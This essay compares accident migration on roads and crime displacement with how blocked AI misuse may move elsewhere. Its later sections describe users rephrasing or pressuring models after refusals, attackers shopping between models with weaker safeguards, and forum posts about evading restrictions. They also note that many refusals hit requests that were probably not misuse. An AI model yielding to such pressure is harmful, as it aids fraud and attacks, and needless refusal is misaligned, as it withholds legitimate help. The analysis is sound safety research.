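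The largest study, *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (Tang, 2017), uses the locations and dates of 2,548 fixed cameras in England, Scotland and Wales. It compares each site with others that would get a camera later. Within 500 metres of a new camera, crashes fell by 17 to 39 per cent and deaths by 58 to 68 per cent, depending on the statistical model. When Tang analysed each 100-metre stretch of road out to 2 kilometres, the benefit was greatest next to the camera and disappeared by 700 metres. Beyond 1.5 kilometres, crashes, serious injuries and deaths rose slightly, which Tang calls suggestive evidence that some drivers speed up after passing the camera.

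Even if the rise is real, it is small. In a 2017 London School of Economics news release, *Speed cameras reduce road accidents and traffic deaths, according to new study*, Tang says the fall around the camera "more than makes up for this increase".

Tang's figure for that local fall in crashes may be too high. The official rules normally required a bad crash record in the three years before a camera went up, so a site's unlucky years would tend to come just before its own camera, while the comparison sites had theirs at other times. When Tang added 694 places that had met the crash thresholds but never got a camera, the estimated fall shrank to 9 per cent. He considers this an underestimate, because crashes at the added places may have fallen without a camera. But crashes at the camera sites would probably have fallen without one too, so the smaller figure could be closer to the truth. If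 the local benefit is smaller, a rebound further out would cancel a larger share of it.

Mountain and colleagues looked for the same effect closer to the cameras and did not find it. Crashes fell by 25 per cent within 250 metres of the camera, by 15 per cent between 250 and 500 metres, and by 12 per cent between 500 metres and 1 kilometre. The last two figures are not statistically significant, but neither suggests a rise. Their data stopped at 1 kilometre, short of the distance at which Tang's rebound begins, so the two studies are compatible. If drivers do speed up again, they seem to do so only some distance from the camera.

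A camera that measures average speed between two points would give drivers no chance to speed undetected until the end of the stretch. Tang recommends that policymakers consider such cameras, along with mobile ones.

Speed might also carry over from one road to another because drivers get used to it. Romo, McDonough and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Spillover Effect from Posted Speed Limit Changes*, examined local roads within a mile of interstates whose speed limits had gone up in Georgia, Michigan and Oregon. They mapped clusters of speed-related crashes before and after the change and found new clusters in all three states, even though the total number of such crashes fell on some of the roads.

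Drivers may well carry their speed over from the interstate, but the study by Romo and colleagues gives only weak evidence that this causes crashes. They take the new clusters as a sign of hidden danger that the totals miss. But clusters of rare events come and go by chance, so a map drawn a few years later will show some new ones whatever the speed limit is. The maps also don't show whether the drivers who crashed had just left the interstate.

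### Drivers take back the safety

Risk compensation means taking more risk because conditions feel safer. A driver may go faster round a widened bend or pay less attention at a junction with new signals, offsetting part of the safety benefit. The Bureau of Transport and Communications Economics notes that most of the crash causation models it reviewed include some adaptation of this kind.

In 1982, the Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, that drivers always return to the level of risk they accept. If so, making a road safer saves no lives in the long run, and only lowering the level of risk drivers accept could. Fukui likened his Japanese result to this theory, which is called risk homeostasis.

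Evans, who doubted that anyone would find convincing evidence of migration, proposed a formula in 1985 that puts both positions on one scale:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × change that engineers expected

Here f stands for the drivers' reaction. If they don't react, f is 0 and crashes fall by as much as the engineers expected. If f is −0.4, an expected fall of 30 per cent becomes a fall of 18 per cent, which is partial compensation. Wilde's theory requires f to be −1, which cancels the whole reduction. If f is below −1, the treatment increases crashes, and if f is above 0, crashes fall by more than expected.

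Evans argued the following year that crash data refute Wilde's theory, because death rates differ greatly between kinds of road and have fallen over the decades as roads and vehicles have improved. Wilde answered that people hold their risk constant per unit of time rather than per mile, so they may respond to a safer road by driving faster and further. But deaths per head of population have also fallen steeply in many rich countries since the 1970s. Wilde's theory is consistent with that fall if people now accept less risk. Unless someone measures the accepted level of risk independently, though, the theory can be fitted to any trend afterwards, so it can't predict which trend will occur.

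The blackspot studies are also evidence against complete compensation. Drivers could see that the Flemish junctions had a new layout, but injury crashes there still fell by about a quarter.

Partial compensation is much more credible, but it alone does not make crashes migrate. If drivers speed up at an improved junction, the extra crashes happen there and are already in the junction's crash count. They reduce the gross effect of the improvement but leave the neighbouring roads no worse off. Crashes rise nearby only if drivers remain less careful on unimproved roads.

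Boyle and Wright thought crashes rose near treated junctions in London because drivers had fewer near misses at those junctions and became less alert. Testing this would require measuring speed or attention just beyond the treated junctions, but the London evidence consists of crash counts. The Philadelphia stop signs may be a better example of drivers carrying a habit to places where it doesn't apply. However, wrongly expecting cross traffic to stop is a mistake about other people's behaviour and doesn't require a willingness to take risks.

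The Bureau draws a practical lesson from the theories of compensation. Engineers should make driving easy without letting drivers underestimate how difficult it is.

### One kind of crash replaces another

Traffic signals and the cameras that enforce them make drivers stop, and a driver who stops suddenly may be hit from behind. This may be why rear-end and side-swipe crashes replaced right-angle ones at the 31 junctions that Short and colleagues studied.

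*Criminal Deterrence when There Are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2020) examines a similar exchange in Houston, which switched off its red-light cameras after a referendum. Gallagher and Fisher explain on an LSE blog that a camera has two opposite effects. Some drivers who would have gone through a yellow or red light now try to stop, which prevents collisions with cross traffic. But to avoid a fine, some stop when it would have been safer to keep going, which leads to rear-end crashes.

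Using 12 years of police records, Gallagher and Fisher found that the cameras had changed the mix of crashes, but found no evidence that they had reduced the total number of crashes or the number of injuries. A summary by the American Economic Association makes the stronger claim that rear-end crashes completely offset the benefit. The findings don't establish that, because a study can miss a modest reduction.

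Houston's police figures seem to conflict with Gallagher and Fisher's result. CityLab's *Why Red Light Cameras Have Big Safety Benefits But Little Support* (2015) reports that crashes at the former camera sites were 116 per cent higher in 2010–2014 than in the previous four years, and major crashes 84 per cent higher. If removing the cameras caused the whole increase, they had been preventing more than half of all crashes at their junctions, about twice the effect of rebuilding a junction in Flanders. A simple before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the removal from that of everything else that changed in Houston over those years, so Gallagher and Fisher's result deserves more weight.

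Such an exchange can still be worthwhile if fewer people are badly hurt, as in the Bureau's sample from New South Wales. In Houston, the number of people badly hurt doesn't seem to have fallen.

### The bottleneck moves

The clearest case of crashes moving along a road comes from lanes that engineers added to Californian freeways in the 1980s to relieve congestion. Traffic flows freely until the new lane ends, and the queue may then form further down the road.

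In *Accident Migration Associated with Lane-Addition Projects on Urban Freeways*, Levine, Golob and Recker (1988) studied two lane additions on Interstate 405. They counted crashes on the stretch with the new lane, on the road leading up to it (upstream) and on the road beyond it (downstream). They compared these with crashes on the rest of the freeway in Los Angeles County and on the opposite carriageway in Orange County. The "expected" numbers below are the crashes each stretch would have had in the two years after the lane opened if it had followed the trend on the comparison road.

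| Stretch of road | Expected crashes | Actual crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, upstream | 1,176 | 903 | −273 |
| Los Angeles, new lane | 466 | 497 | +31 |
| Los Angeles, downstream | 765 | 971 | +206 |
| Orange County, upstream | 193 | 211 | +18 |
| Orange County, new lane | 146 | 99 | −47 |
| Orange County, downstream | 173 | 203 | +30 |

In Los Angeles, crashes fell upstream and rose downstream. Both changes were statistically significant, and they nearly cancelled out. The types of crash suggest that the cause was probably congestion rather than chance. Relative to the comparison road, rear-end crashes, which are typical of queues, fell by 36 per cent upstream and rose by 37 per cent downstream. Broadside crashes and overturned vehicles, which have little to do with queues, did not change significantly.

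In Orange County, the new lane had not created a bottleneck downstream. Crashes fell by 47 on the stretch with the lane but rose by a total of 48 on either side of it, so the whole area was no safer than expected. Levine and colleagues concluded that there was no migration. Neither rise is statistically significant by itself, and both may be chance. However, the downstream rise became significant when the researchers ended that stretch two and a half miles earlier. Orange County is therefore better described as having migration too small to establish than as having none.

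A carpool lane on another Los Angeles freeway, State Route 91, had a similar effect. *Safety Impacts Associated with Installation of HOV Lanes* (Golob and Recker, 1988) found that the worst afternoon congestion moved to the end of the new lane and beyond, and that crashes moved with it while their total stayed about the same. Golob and Recker expect a new lane to improve safety overall where the next bottleneck is less severe.

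### Where to look for the missing crashes

The moving bottleneck has the best evidence of these causes, because the types of crash changed in the way we would expect from congestion. There is also good evidence that one type of crash can replace another, but a count of all crashes at the site already includes this effect. Diverted traffic clearly can cause migration, although it caused little or none in London. The evidence that drivers speed up after passing a camera is only suggestive, and the evidence that they stay careless after an improved junction is weaker still.

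An evaluator has to look in a different place for each cause. A search within 500 metres of the site, as in the Cheshire study, would miss both the rebound that Tang reports and most of the downstream crashes in Los Angeles. The last column of the table gives a possible counterpart in AI use for each cause. These still need to be checked, because the road studies provide no evidence that they occur.

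| Cause | Where crashes should rise | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic takes another route | On the alternative roads, especially if they were quiet before | A user whose request one model refuses takes it to another model. |
| Drivers speed up once they are past | On the same road, beyond the reach of enforcement | A user behaves well on a monitored service and resumes misuse where nobody is watching. |
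| Drivers take back the safety | At the treated site, and nearby only if drivers stay less careful | A company that trusts its model's safeguards stops checking what people do with the model. |
| One kind of crash replaces another | At the treated site, in a different category | A fraudster who can't get help with fake invoices asks for help with fake job adverts. |
| The bottleneck moves | Downstream, at the next point where traffic backs up | A faster automatic filter passes more doubtful requests to human reviewers, who then miss more of them. |

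## What happens when the people being stopped can choose another route?

A drunk driver who knows where a police checkpoint is can plan a way around it, whereas drivers don't plan their crashes. *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run policy experiments, describes a trial of this in Rajasthan. Researchers randomly picked 123 of 183 police stations to run evening checkpoints. Some stations ran them on the same day each week, always at the spot the local chief thought best. Others chose one of three spots at random each time.

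The fixed checkpoints had no effect on night-time accidents or deaths, probably because drivers learned where they were and took other roads. Where the checkpoints rotated, J-PAL reports that accidents fell by 29 per cent and deaths by 30 per cent. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) put these falls at 17 and 25 per cent in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in both accounts only the unpredictable, rotating checkpoints worked. Daytime accidents rose by nearly 10 per cent where these checkpoints were used, and J-PAL suggests that some people had started drinking earlier in the day. That would be migration to another time of day, for which road researchers in 1995 had only an anecdote.

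### Six kinds of displacement

Critics often say that locks, cameras and patrols only move crime around. In 1976 Reppetto listed five ways this could happen. An offender may change the place, time, target, method or type of offence. Barr and Pease added a sixth in 1990, in which a new offender replaces one who has stopped. Apart from the drug dealer, the examples below come from *Displacement*, Hesseling's 1994 review of 55 studies.

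| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | Four London Underground stations installed cameras, and some thefts and robberies moved to stations without them. |
| Time | A campaign in Plymouth urged drivers to lock their cars, and some car crime moved to the early hours of the morning. |
| Target | New cars in England had to have steering locks from 1971, and the risk of theft almost doubled for older cars without them. |
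| Method | London post offices put up security screens, and more robbers threatened staff with guns at the screen. |
| Offence | Police in a Dutch city reduced theft from cars, and some offenders turned to bicycle theft and shoplifting. |
| Offender | Police arrest a drug dealer, and another dealer takes over the customers. |

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for American police, argues in *Defining Displacement* that the last kind is replacement, because the people who were stopped have not switched to something else. The other five can occur together. A burglar may move to a new neighbourhood, work at a different hour and use a different tool, so an evaluator who checks for only one of these changes may misjudge the total displacement.

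Displacement can leave people better off, which Barr and Pease called benign, or worse off, which they called malign. The post office robbers switched to a method that usually failed, and successful robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. In Germany, after banks improved their security, some robbers moved on to drugstores and other businesses, where they used more violence. The researcher who studied them suspected that shop owners were more likely to fight back.

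### When an alternative is suitable

A blocked offender may not want any of the available alternatives. In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features of a crime that make it attractive and possible for a particular person. These include what it pays, how risky it is, what skills it takes and whether it involves confronting a victim. They argue that people will switch only to a crime that resembles the old one in the respects that matter to them.

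The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* describes two relevant cases. In the early 1990s, New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines. Crime at the machines fell, and there was no sign that bank robberies or other robberies rose as a result. Robbing a bank also yields cash, but it is much harder than robbing someone at a cash machine. In Newport News, Virginia, police closed a street-corner marijuana market, and people claimed that the dealers had moved to another corner. The market there was smaller and sold heroin, and none of the marijuana dealers worked in it.

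The theory is less useful if researchers apply it only afterwards, because they can explain any failure to switch by saying the alternative was unsuitable, much as Wilde could explain any trend in road deaths by a change in the risk people accept. Interviews with offenders provide a more independent check. Bennett and Wright questioned 128 imprisoned burglars in 1984, about half of whom had at some time been unable to complete a burglary. Of these, 43 per cent said they had then committed the crime elsewhere and 41 per cent that they had given up, at least for a while. In a later Dutch study, 72 per cent of burglars who had failed to get into a house chose another target. As Hesseling notes, studies like these mostly cover committed criminals, so the average offender is probably easier to discourage.

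### How often researchers find displacement

Of Hesseling's 55 studies, 33 found some displacement and 22 found none. No study found that all the crime had moved.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is a broader review. It covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding instead of trying to change the people who commit it. Many evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement, so the review contains more than 570 separate checks. The table also shows how often evaluators saw the opposite, a diffusion of benefits.

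| What might change | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion of benefits seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26 per cent is a share of checks, not of crimes, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of prevented crime moves elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. A small shift therefore counted as much as a large one, and an unrelated rise in crime could count too. Only 13 studies had the data Guerette and Bowers needed to compare the size of the shift with the local drop in crime, using the weighted displacement quotient. On average, the projects in those studies still reduced crime after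 accounting for any displacement to nearby areas.

The review found displacement and diffusion equally common only when all its checks are counted together, though people often cite the result without that limit. Diffusion is more common than displacement for changes of place, which make up almost half of the checks. In the other 300 checks, evaluators saw displacement in 28 per cent and diffusion in 17 per cent. The optimistic reading therefore depends on studies of neighbouring streets and is weaker for offenders who change their method, target or crime.

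Clarke and Weisburd proposed two explanations in 1994 for diffusion, in which places that nobody has protected also benefit. Offenders may overestimate how far a measure reaches, or they may decide that the remaining opportunities aren't worth the effort. A bus company in northern England put real or dummy cameras on five of its 80 double-deckers, and vandalism fell across the whole fleet. Many children apparently believed that most buses had cameras. The company had also advertised the scheme on television and visited schools, so the cameras may not explain the whole drop. The benefit can also wear off. When New York put far more police on its subway at night in 1965, robberies fell by day as well, but they began to rise again after about eight months.

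Later reviews of policing mostly find that crime rarely moves to nearby streets in large amounts. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a summary from a British centre for security research, reports movement to another place in 28 studies, half of them about surveillance schemes such as police patrols. It reports other kinds of displacement much less often and describes diffusion as more likely than displacement. However, researchers also look for those other kinds much less often, and only 5 per cent of the checks in Guerette and Bowers's review were for movement to another time.

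### The Bogotá experiment

Most evaluations of "hot spots" policing, which concentrates patrols on the streets with the most crime, have been small. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) point out that the median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and that some studies looked for displacement only one or two blocks away. They worked with the city of Bogotá to run a much larger test.

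The police identified 1,919 troubled street segments, each running from one junction to the next. The researchers then assigned treatments at random. For eight months, 756 segments received 77 minutes of patrol a day on top of the usual 92. The city sent crews to repair lights and clear rubbish on 201 segments, 75 of which also had the extra patrols.

Random assignment removes the main weakness of the London crash study. The treated streets were no unluckier on average than the untreated ones, so regression to the mean should affect both groups equally. To look for displacement, the researchers compared streets within 250 metres of a treated segment with streets further away. They also simulated the random assignment many times to see how large a difference chance alone could produce.

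Their best estimate was that the treatments prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, while crime in the city as a whole rose by about 800, or 2 per cent. That implies some 900 extra crimes nearby. Almost 78,000 other street segments lay within 250 metres of the treated ones, so there was less than one extra crime for every 80 segments, too few for anyone to notice locally. The margin of error includes no change, so the experiment does not prove that total crime rose. It is better evidence that total crime did not fall much. The final version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), ruled out a total reduction of more than 2 per cent.

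Property crime and violent crime seemed to respond differently. The 2019 version estimated 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones across treated and nearby streets combined. Neither figure is statistically significant, but the difference between them is. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who avoids one street still wants money and will steal on another, whereas someone kept from a fight may not want one an hour later.

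This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the fall in violence is weak. The 2019 version also reported a possible 5 per cent fall in homicides and rapes across the city, but the abstract of the 2021 article omits this result. J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia* calls the results for violent crime ambiguous.

Property crimes committed for gain do not always move when police block them. In Medellín, Colombia, researchers randomly gave 384 of 967 hot spots extra patrols for six months. *Hot spots policing in a high crime environment* reports no displacement. Car theft, which is usually committed for gain, fell in nearby hot spots too, and by about 11 per cent across the city.

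### Cases where much of the harm moved

American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a 1978 study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. Landes measured the gross effect, while Enders and Sandler (1993) looked at what happened to other kinds of attack.

They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to test whether the number of each kind of attack changed when governments introduced new security measures. Their statistical model predicted each count from the recent counts of every kind of attack. After the metal detectors came in, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose. The University of Alabama reports that Enders found terrorists replaced hijackings one for one with other complicated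 operations such as kidnapping. Sandler told the NSF, the US government's science funding agency, that fortifying embassies reduced attacks on the buildings but led terrorists to assassinate more officials and soldiers outside them.

Even if one kidnapping replaced each hijacking, the harm may not have stayed the same, since a hijacking can endanger far more people. There was also no comparison case without metal detectors, and an agreement against hijacking that the United States and Cuba made in the same year may explain part of the fall. Still, the switch makes sense, because a group that wants hostages and publicity can get both without boarding a plane.

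Payment cards are another likely case. A chip makes a card hard to copy, but it gives no protection when a buyer types the card number into a website. Banking industry figures show that fraud in shops fell after Britain adopted chip cards in the mid-2000s, while losses on purchases made online, by phone or by post more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because online shopping was growing fast. The totals also can't show whether card counterfeiters moved online or new criminals started there.

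When an illegal online service is closed, its customers can look for another. In November 2014 an international police operation called Onymous shut down several drug markets on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that many dealers retired soon afterwards, but that the market adapted and prices didn't rise. They judged the effect limited in time and scope.

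Attack-for-hire services, or "booters", flood a victim's website with traffic for a small fee. Collier and colleagues reported in 2019 that attacks fell only briefly after police took down a single booter. After an FBI-led operation in December 2018 took down a group of booters and included arrests, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Customers who lose one booter can easily find another, but a wider operation removes many alternatives at once. The arrests may also have frightened people off, so the lack of alternatives may not explain the whole difference.

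### Domestic gas and suicide

The best evidence that blocking one route can prevent harm without moving it elsewhere comes from research on suicide. In the early 1960s the gas supplied to British homes contained carbon monoxide, and in 1963 people used this gas in about 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide, and by 1975 suicides by gas had almost disappeared. Over the same period the yearly number of suicides from all causes fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicide was increasing in most other European countries.

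Gas accounted for roughly 2,300 deaths in 1963 and the total fell by about 2,000, so deaths by other methods rose by fewer than 300. Even if that whole increase came from people who would otherwise have used gas, only about one in eight switched to another method. The true share could be higher if deaths by other methods would have fallen without the change in the gas supply.

Two studies make that less likely. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that gas suicides fell in every age group and in both sexes, in step with the gas's carbon monoxide content. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, note that unemployment was rising in those years, and that rising unemployment in Britain had usually coincided with more suicides. Between 1955 and 1980, suicides by other methods had a correlation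 of 0.88 with unemployment. Unemployment may therefore explain the small increase in other methods better than switching does, although two series that both rise over time often correlate without being connected.

The effect looked weaker in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), argue that a coincidental rise in suicides by other methods hid the benefit there. They may be right, but yearly totals can't distinguish a coincidental rise from people switching methods. The case for little displacement is therefore strong in England and Wales but uncertain in Scotland and the Netherlands.

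Clarke and Mayhew argued from the gas story that if removing an easy opportunity can prevent an act as serious as suicide, it should prevent many crimes too. The inference is reasonable for crimes that depend on a passing impulse, but weaker for crimes by fraudsters or terrorist groups, whose reasons for acting may last for years.

### Motive, cost and a close substitute

The gas case suggests that whether harm moves to another route depends as much on how long the motive lasts as on how strong it is. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be desperate and yet safe a few days later, whereas a terrorist group that can't hijack a plane this month can plan a kidnapping for next year.

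Two London studies by Roger Matthews show the effect of commitment more directly. In Finsbury Park, police patrols and road closures almost ended street prostitution, with very little sign that it had moved. Many of the women had come in by train for the day because it was an easy way to earn money, and they stopped when it became difficult. A similar approach elsewhere in London moved the trade to other places and, to some extent, other hours. Matthews attributed the difference to the stronger commitment of the women there.

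Switching also takes time and effort. An offender has to find a new place, learn how to work there and perhaps deal with rivals who already control it. A measure that only delays determined people may therefore still prevent some harm. Switching is easiest when the alternative is nearly identical to what they did before. An English car thief in 1971 could pass over a new car with a steering lock and use the same skills to take an older one parked beside it.

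The obvious remedy is to protect the substitutes too. In 1971 Sweden began to require identification from everyone who paid by cheque, so a forger could not get round the rule by going to a different shop. Forgeries fell, and researchers found no displacement to other crimes. Hesseling noticed that most of the studies that found no displacement involved measures covering a whole neighbourhood, city or country. But protecting every target of one kind can leave another kind close by. When New York's buses began to accept only exact fares in 1969, bus robberies fell by 98 per cent, but subway robberies, which had been growing by 46 per cent a year, then grew by 92 per cent.

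These comparisons are informal. Motive, cost and substitutes often vary together, and few studies change one while holding the others fixed. The Rajasthan trial comes closest. The researchers randomly assigned how predictable the checkpoints were, how often they ran and who staffed them, so they could judge the effect of predictability separately. Only the checkpoints that drivers couldn't predict reduced accidents, and they reduced them more when they were held more often.

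### Displacement too far away to see

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concedes that an evaluator who counts crimes one or two blocks away will miss a burglar who crosses the city or takes up internet fraud. Offenders may also move to places where the evaluator has no data, or to crimes that victims seldom report, so the published reviews may undercount displacement.

The usual answer is that offenders prefer places they know, around their homes, their friends and their daily journeys, so displacement should be greatest near the treated area and fade with distance. This pattern is called familiarity decay. If crime hasn't risen in neighbouring areas, it probably hasn't risen farther away. In an evaluation of a British programme to regenerate poor neighbourhoods, 23 per cent of the 383 zones around the treated areas showed signs that the benefits had spread to them, and only 2 per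 cent showed signs of displacement.

That answer works only where distance makes switching harder. In Liverpool, young offenders seem to have travelled further and further to commit crimes as a prevention project expanded. Online, an unfamiliar website may be as easy to reach as a familiar one, and a person who switches between AI services doesn't have to travel. In such cases, finding no displacement nearby is weak evidence that none occurred elsewhere.

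Studying a larger area is of limited help. Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?*, found only 17 studies of extra patrols across areas such as police beats, precincts or whole jurisdictions. The same displacement is also harder to detect in a larger area. If 50 crimes move into a district that normally has 500, the count rises by 10 per cent. Spread across a city that has 50,000, they raise the count by 0.1 per cent, which ordinary variation would hide.

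The gas research largely avoids the problem because it used a count of all suicides in the country. Anyone who switched to another method, in any town, would still appear in the total. Enders and Sandler likewise counted many kinds of attack around the world. Most crimes have no such complete record, so the reviews can show that displacement to nearby streets is usually limited but can't rule out larger movements to distant places or to crimes that nobody counted.

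## How does deliberate misuse differ from crashes, and when does blocking one route still help?

The argument from roads to AI misuse is short: making one site safer can increase crashes at the sites around it, so a safeguard in one channel can increase misuse in neighbouring channels. To carry over the road evidence as well, including what it suggests about how much harm moves and where, AI would have to resemble roads in four respects:

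1. Nobody at the site is trying to bring the harm about.
2. Each site has fixed neighbours.
3. People at one site don't tell others where the weak points are.
4. The danger at a treated site stays much the same once the work is finished.

These are roughly true of roads, but none of them is reliably true of AI misuse.

### Misusers want the result

Unlike a driver, who loses something in a crash, a fraudster gains something by getting a convincing letter from a chatbot, and he still wants the letter if the chatbot refuses.

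Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) showed in *Nature plays with dice* that a defender with a limited budget should guard against chance by concentrating the money on the sites where it prevents the most harm. If an adversary picks the target, the defender should instead spread the money to make the most vulnerable sites less vulnerable.

For example, suppose an incident would do 10 units of damage at one site and 8 at another, and the defender has the budget to remove 8 units in total. Spending it all on the first site leaves 2 and 8, while splitting it can leave 5 and 5. If accidents strike both sites equally often, the average damage is 5 under either plan. But an adversary who always attacks the site where the damage would be greater does 8 units under the first plan and 5 under the second.

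Few misusers are like this adversary, who knows every site and can reach any of them without effort. Drivers also have a destination in mind, and they take another street when a barrier closes the usual one. A blocked misuser is therefore most like a driver looking for a detour, except that the misuser intends the harm.

### Neighbours depend on the cost of switching

Engineers who rebuild a junction know which roads adjoin it. With AI misuse, the closest alternatives to a blocked route are the ones that are easiest to switch to, and these can change whenever a company releases a model or adds a safeguard.

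Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat four leading models' safeguards against requests about weapons and hacking. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, so people stopped by one could "shop around" for another. This is evidence of a coverage gap but not of displacement, since the testers did not follow any real misusers.

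Open-weight models are another alternative, and often a cheaper one. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several on simulated cyberattacks. A long attack cost about $85 to run on the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On open-weight models, it cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

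Those figures use the developers' advertised prices and leave out the hardware and skill needed to run a model privately. Hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because of those requirements, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

### Misusers compare notes

People who misuse AI have a reason to tell each other where safeguards are weak. Drivers warn each other about speed cameras, but because crashes are unintended, they have no reason to share ways of causing them. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) covers more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground forums, over 77 per cent of which were about getting round the restrictions on public models. The figure comes from a security company, and a post about evading a safeguard doesn't show that anyone succeeded. It does suggest that one person's discovery can quickly make it easier for many others to switch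 routes.

Clymer and colleagues point out that novices may cause harm using methods that other members of the public found and shared. But developers can read the same forums. In their safety case, the developer pays people to report weaknesses, buys information about others on the black market and updates its safeguards every day. Timm and colleagues likewise expected widely shared prompts to work less well because providers patch them, although the idea behind a prompt often survives in a new form. Sharing a weakness therefore spreads it faster but may also lead developers to fix it sooner.

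### Both sides learn

Drivers need time to get used to a new junction, and in Cheshire the apparent rise in crashes spread outwards over two years. But the junction does not change in response to drivers, and they are not trying to defeat it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who kept trying after a safeguard stopped them. A user linked to Chinese security services asked Claude for a report on potential troublemakers. Claude refused, but the user tried again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. A suspected Russian espionage group automated this trial and error. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it.

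Defenders also learn, but unevenly. When Timm and colleagues tested one company's new model, they found none of the reliable weaknesses in biology that they had found in its predecessor. In the other four fields, the new model had about as many as before, or more. An estimate of displacement in AI can therefore go out of date within months, even if it was right at first.

### Many people stop when refused

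These differences raise the likelihood of displacement most among people who are determined to succeed. Many misusers may be casual and may lose interest after a refusal.

The best evidence comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, who used public logs of conversations with 15 language models between 2023 and 2025. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so which users it refuses is partly luck. Kireyev relied on this randomness. Simply comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who ask risky questions tend to leave sooner whatever the answer.

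Kireyev could measure the effect of a refusal well in 13 cases. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The largest drop was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Kireyev's figures imply that about a third of the users it refused would have continued if it had answered, but only about a sixth did.

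Most users who stayed after a refusal still wanted the same thing. Of their messages that contained text, 58 per cent repeated or rephrased the request, and about 20 per cent tried to manipulate or pressure the model into answering. But such messages followed only about 9 per cent of the roughly 22,200 refusals in these 13 cases.

The other 91 per cent did not necessarily give up. Most of these conversations would have ended after one exchange anyway, and a user could open a new chat or go to another service without leaving a trace in the log. Many of the requests were probably not misuse, because Kireyev included anything with a slight sign of risk. His study shows that refusals deter some people and that a minority persist, but it can't measure how many misusers go elsewhere.

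Interviews show similarly varied reactions. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with people whom a chatbot had refused during conversations about their mental health. Some came to accept the refusal, others gave up on chatbots, and one moved from ChatGPT to Gemini. These people were looking for support, so fraudsters may react differently.

As in road safety, an evaluator has to count the net effect and allow for regression to the mean, whether users are casual or determined.

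### A model of net harm

A simple model shows how much displacement it takes to cancel the benefit of a safeguard. Suppose N people each make one harmful attempt in a channel. A safeguard stops a share b of the attempts, each of which would have caused harm h. Of the people it stops, a share d try elsewhere. They succeed with probability q, and each one who succeeds causes harm g. Then

gross harm averted = N × b × h

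harm that reappears elsewhere = N × b × d × q × g

net harm averted = N × b × (h − d × q × g)

If 1,000 people attempt misuse, with b = 0.8, h = 1, d = 0.5, q = 0.6 and g = 1, the safeguard stops 800 of them. Of those 800, 400 try elsewhere and 240 succeed. The safeguard therefore averts a net 560 units of harm, but a company that looks only at its own service would report 800.

Now suppose the alternative is four times as harmful, so g = 4. The 240 successes cause 960 units of harm and the net figure is −160, which means the safeguard has increased total harm.

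A safeguard backfires when d × q × g is greater than h. With these values of d and q, the alternative would have to be more than 3.3 times as harmful as the original. The condition doesn't include b, so making the filter stricter can't fix a safeguard that backfires and would only send more people to the worse route. If g is no greater than h, the safeguard can't backfire, because d and q are never more than 1.

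The harm g covers everything a person goes on to do by the new route, so it could be large where nobody can intervene. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The ban ended his work with Claude but didn't affect the platform, which ran on a local model. Still, anyone who opposes a safeguard because it will drive people somewhere worse needs evidence about d, q and g together, not just an example of a more dangerous alternative.

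A more common objection is that blocked users can easily get the same help elsewhere. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a locally run open-weight model is now good enough for ordinary hacking. If so, q may be close to 1 for that use. But if d is 0.5 and the harm is equal, the safeguard would still avert 400 units. The benefit disappears only if nearly everyone it stops goes elsewhere.

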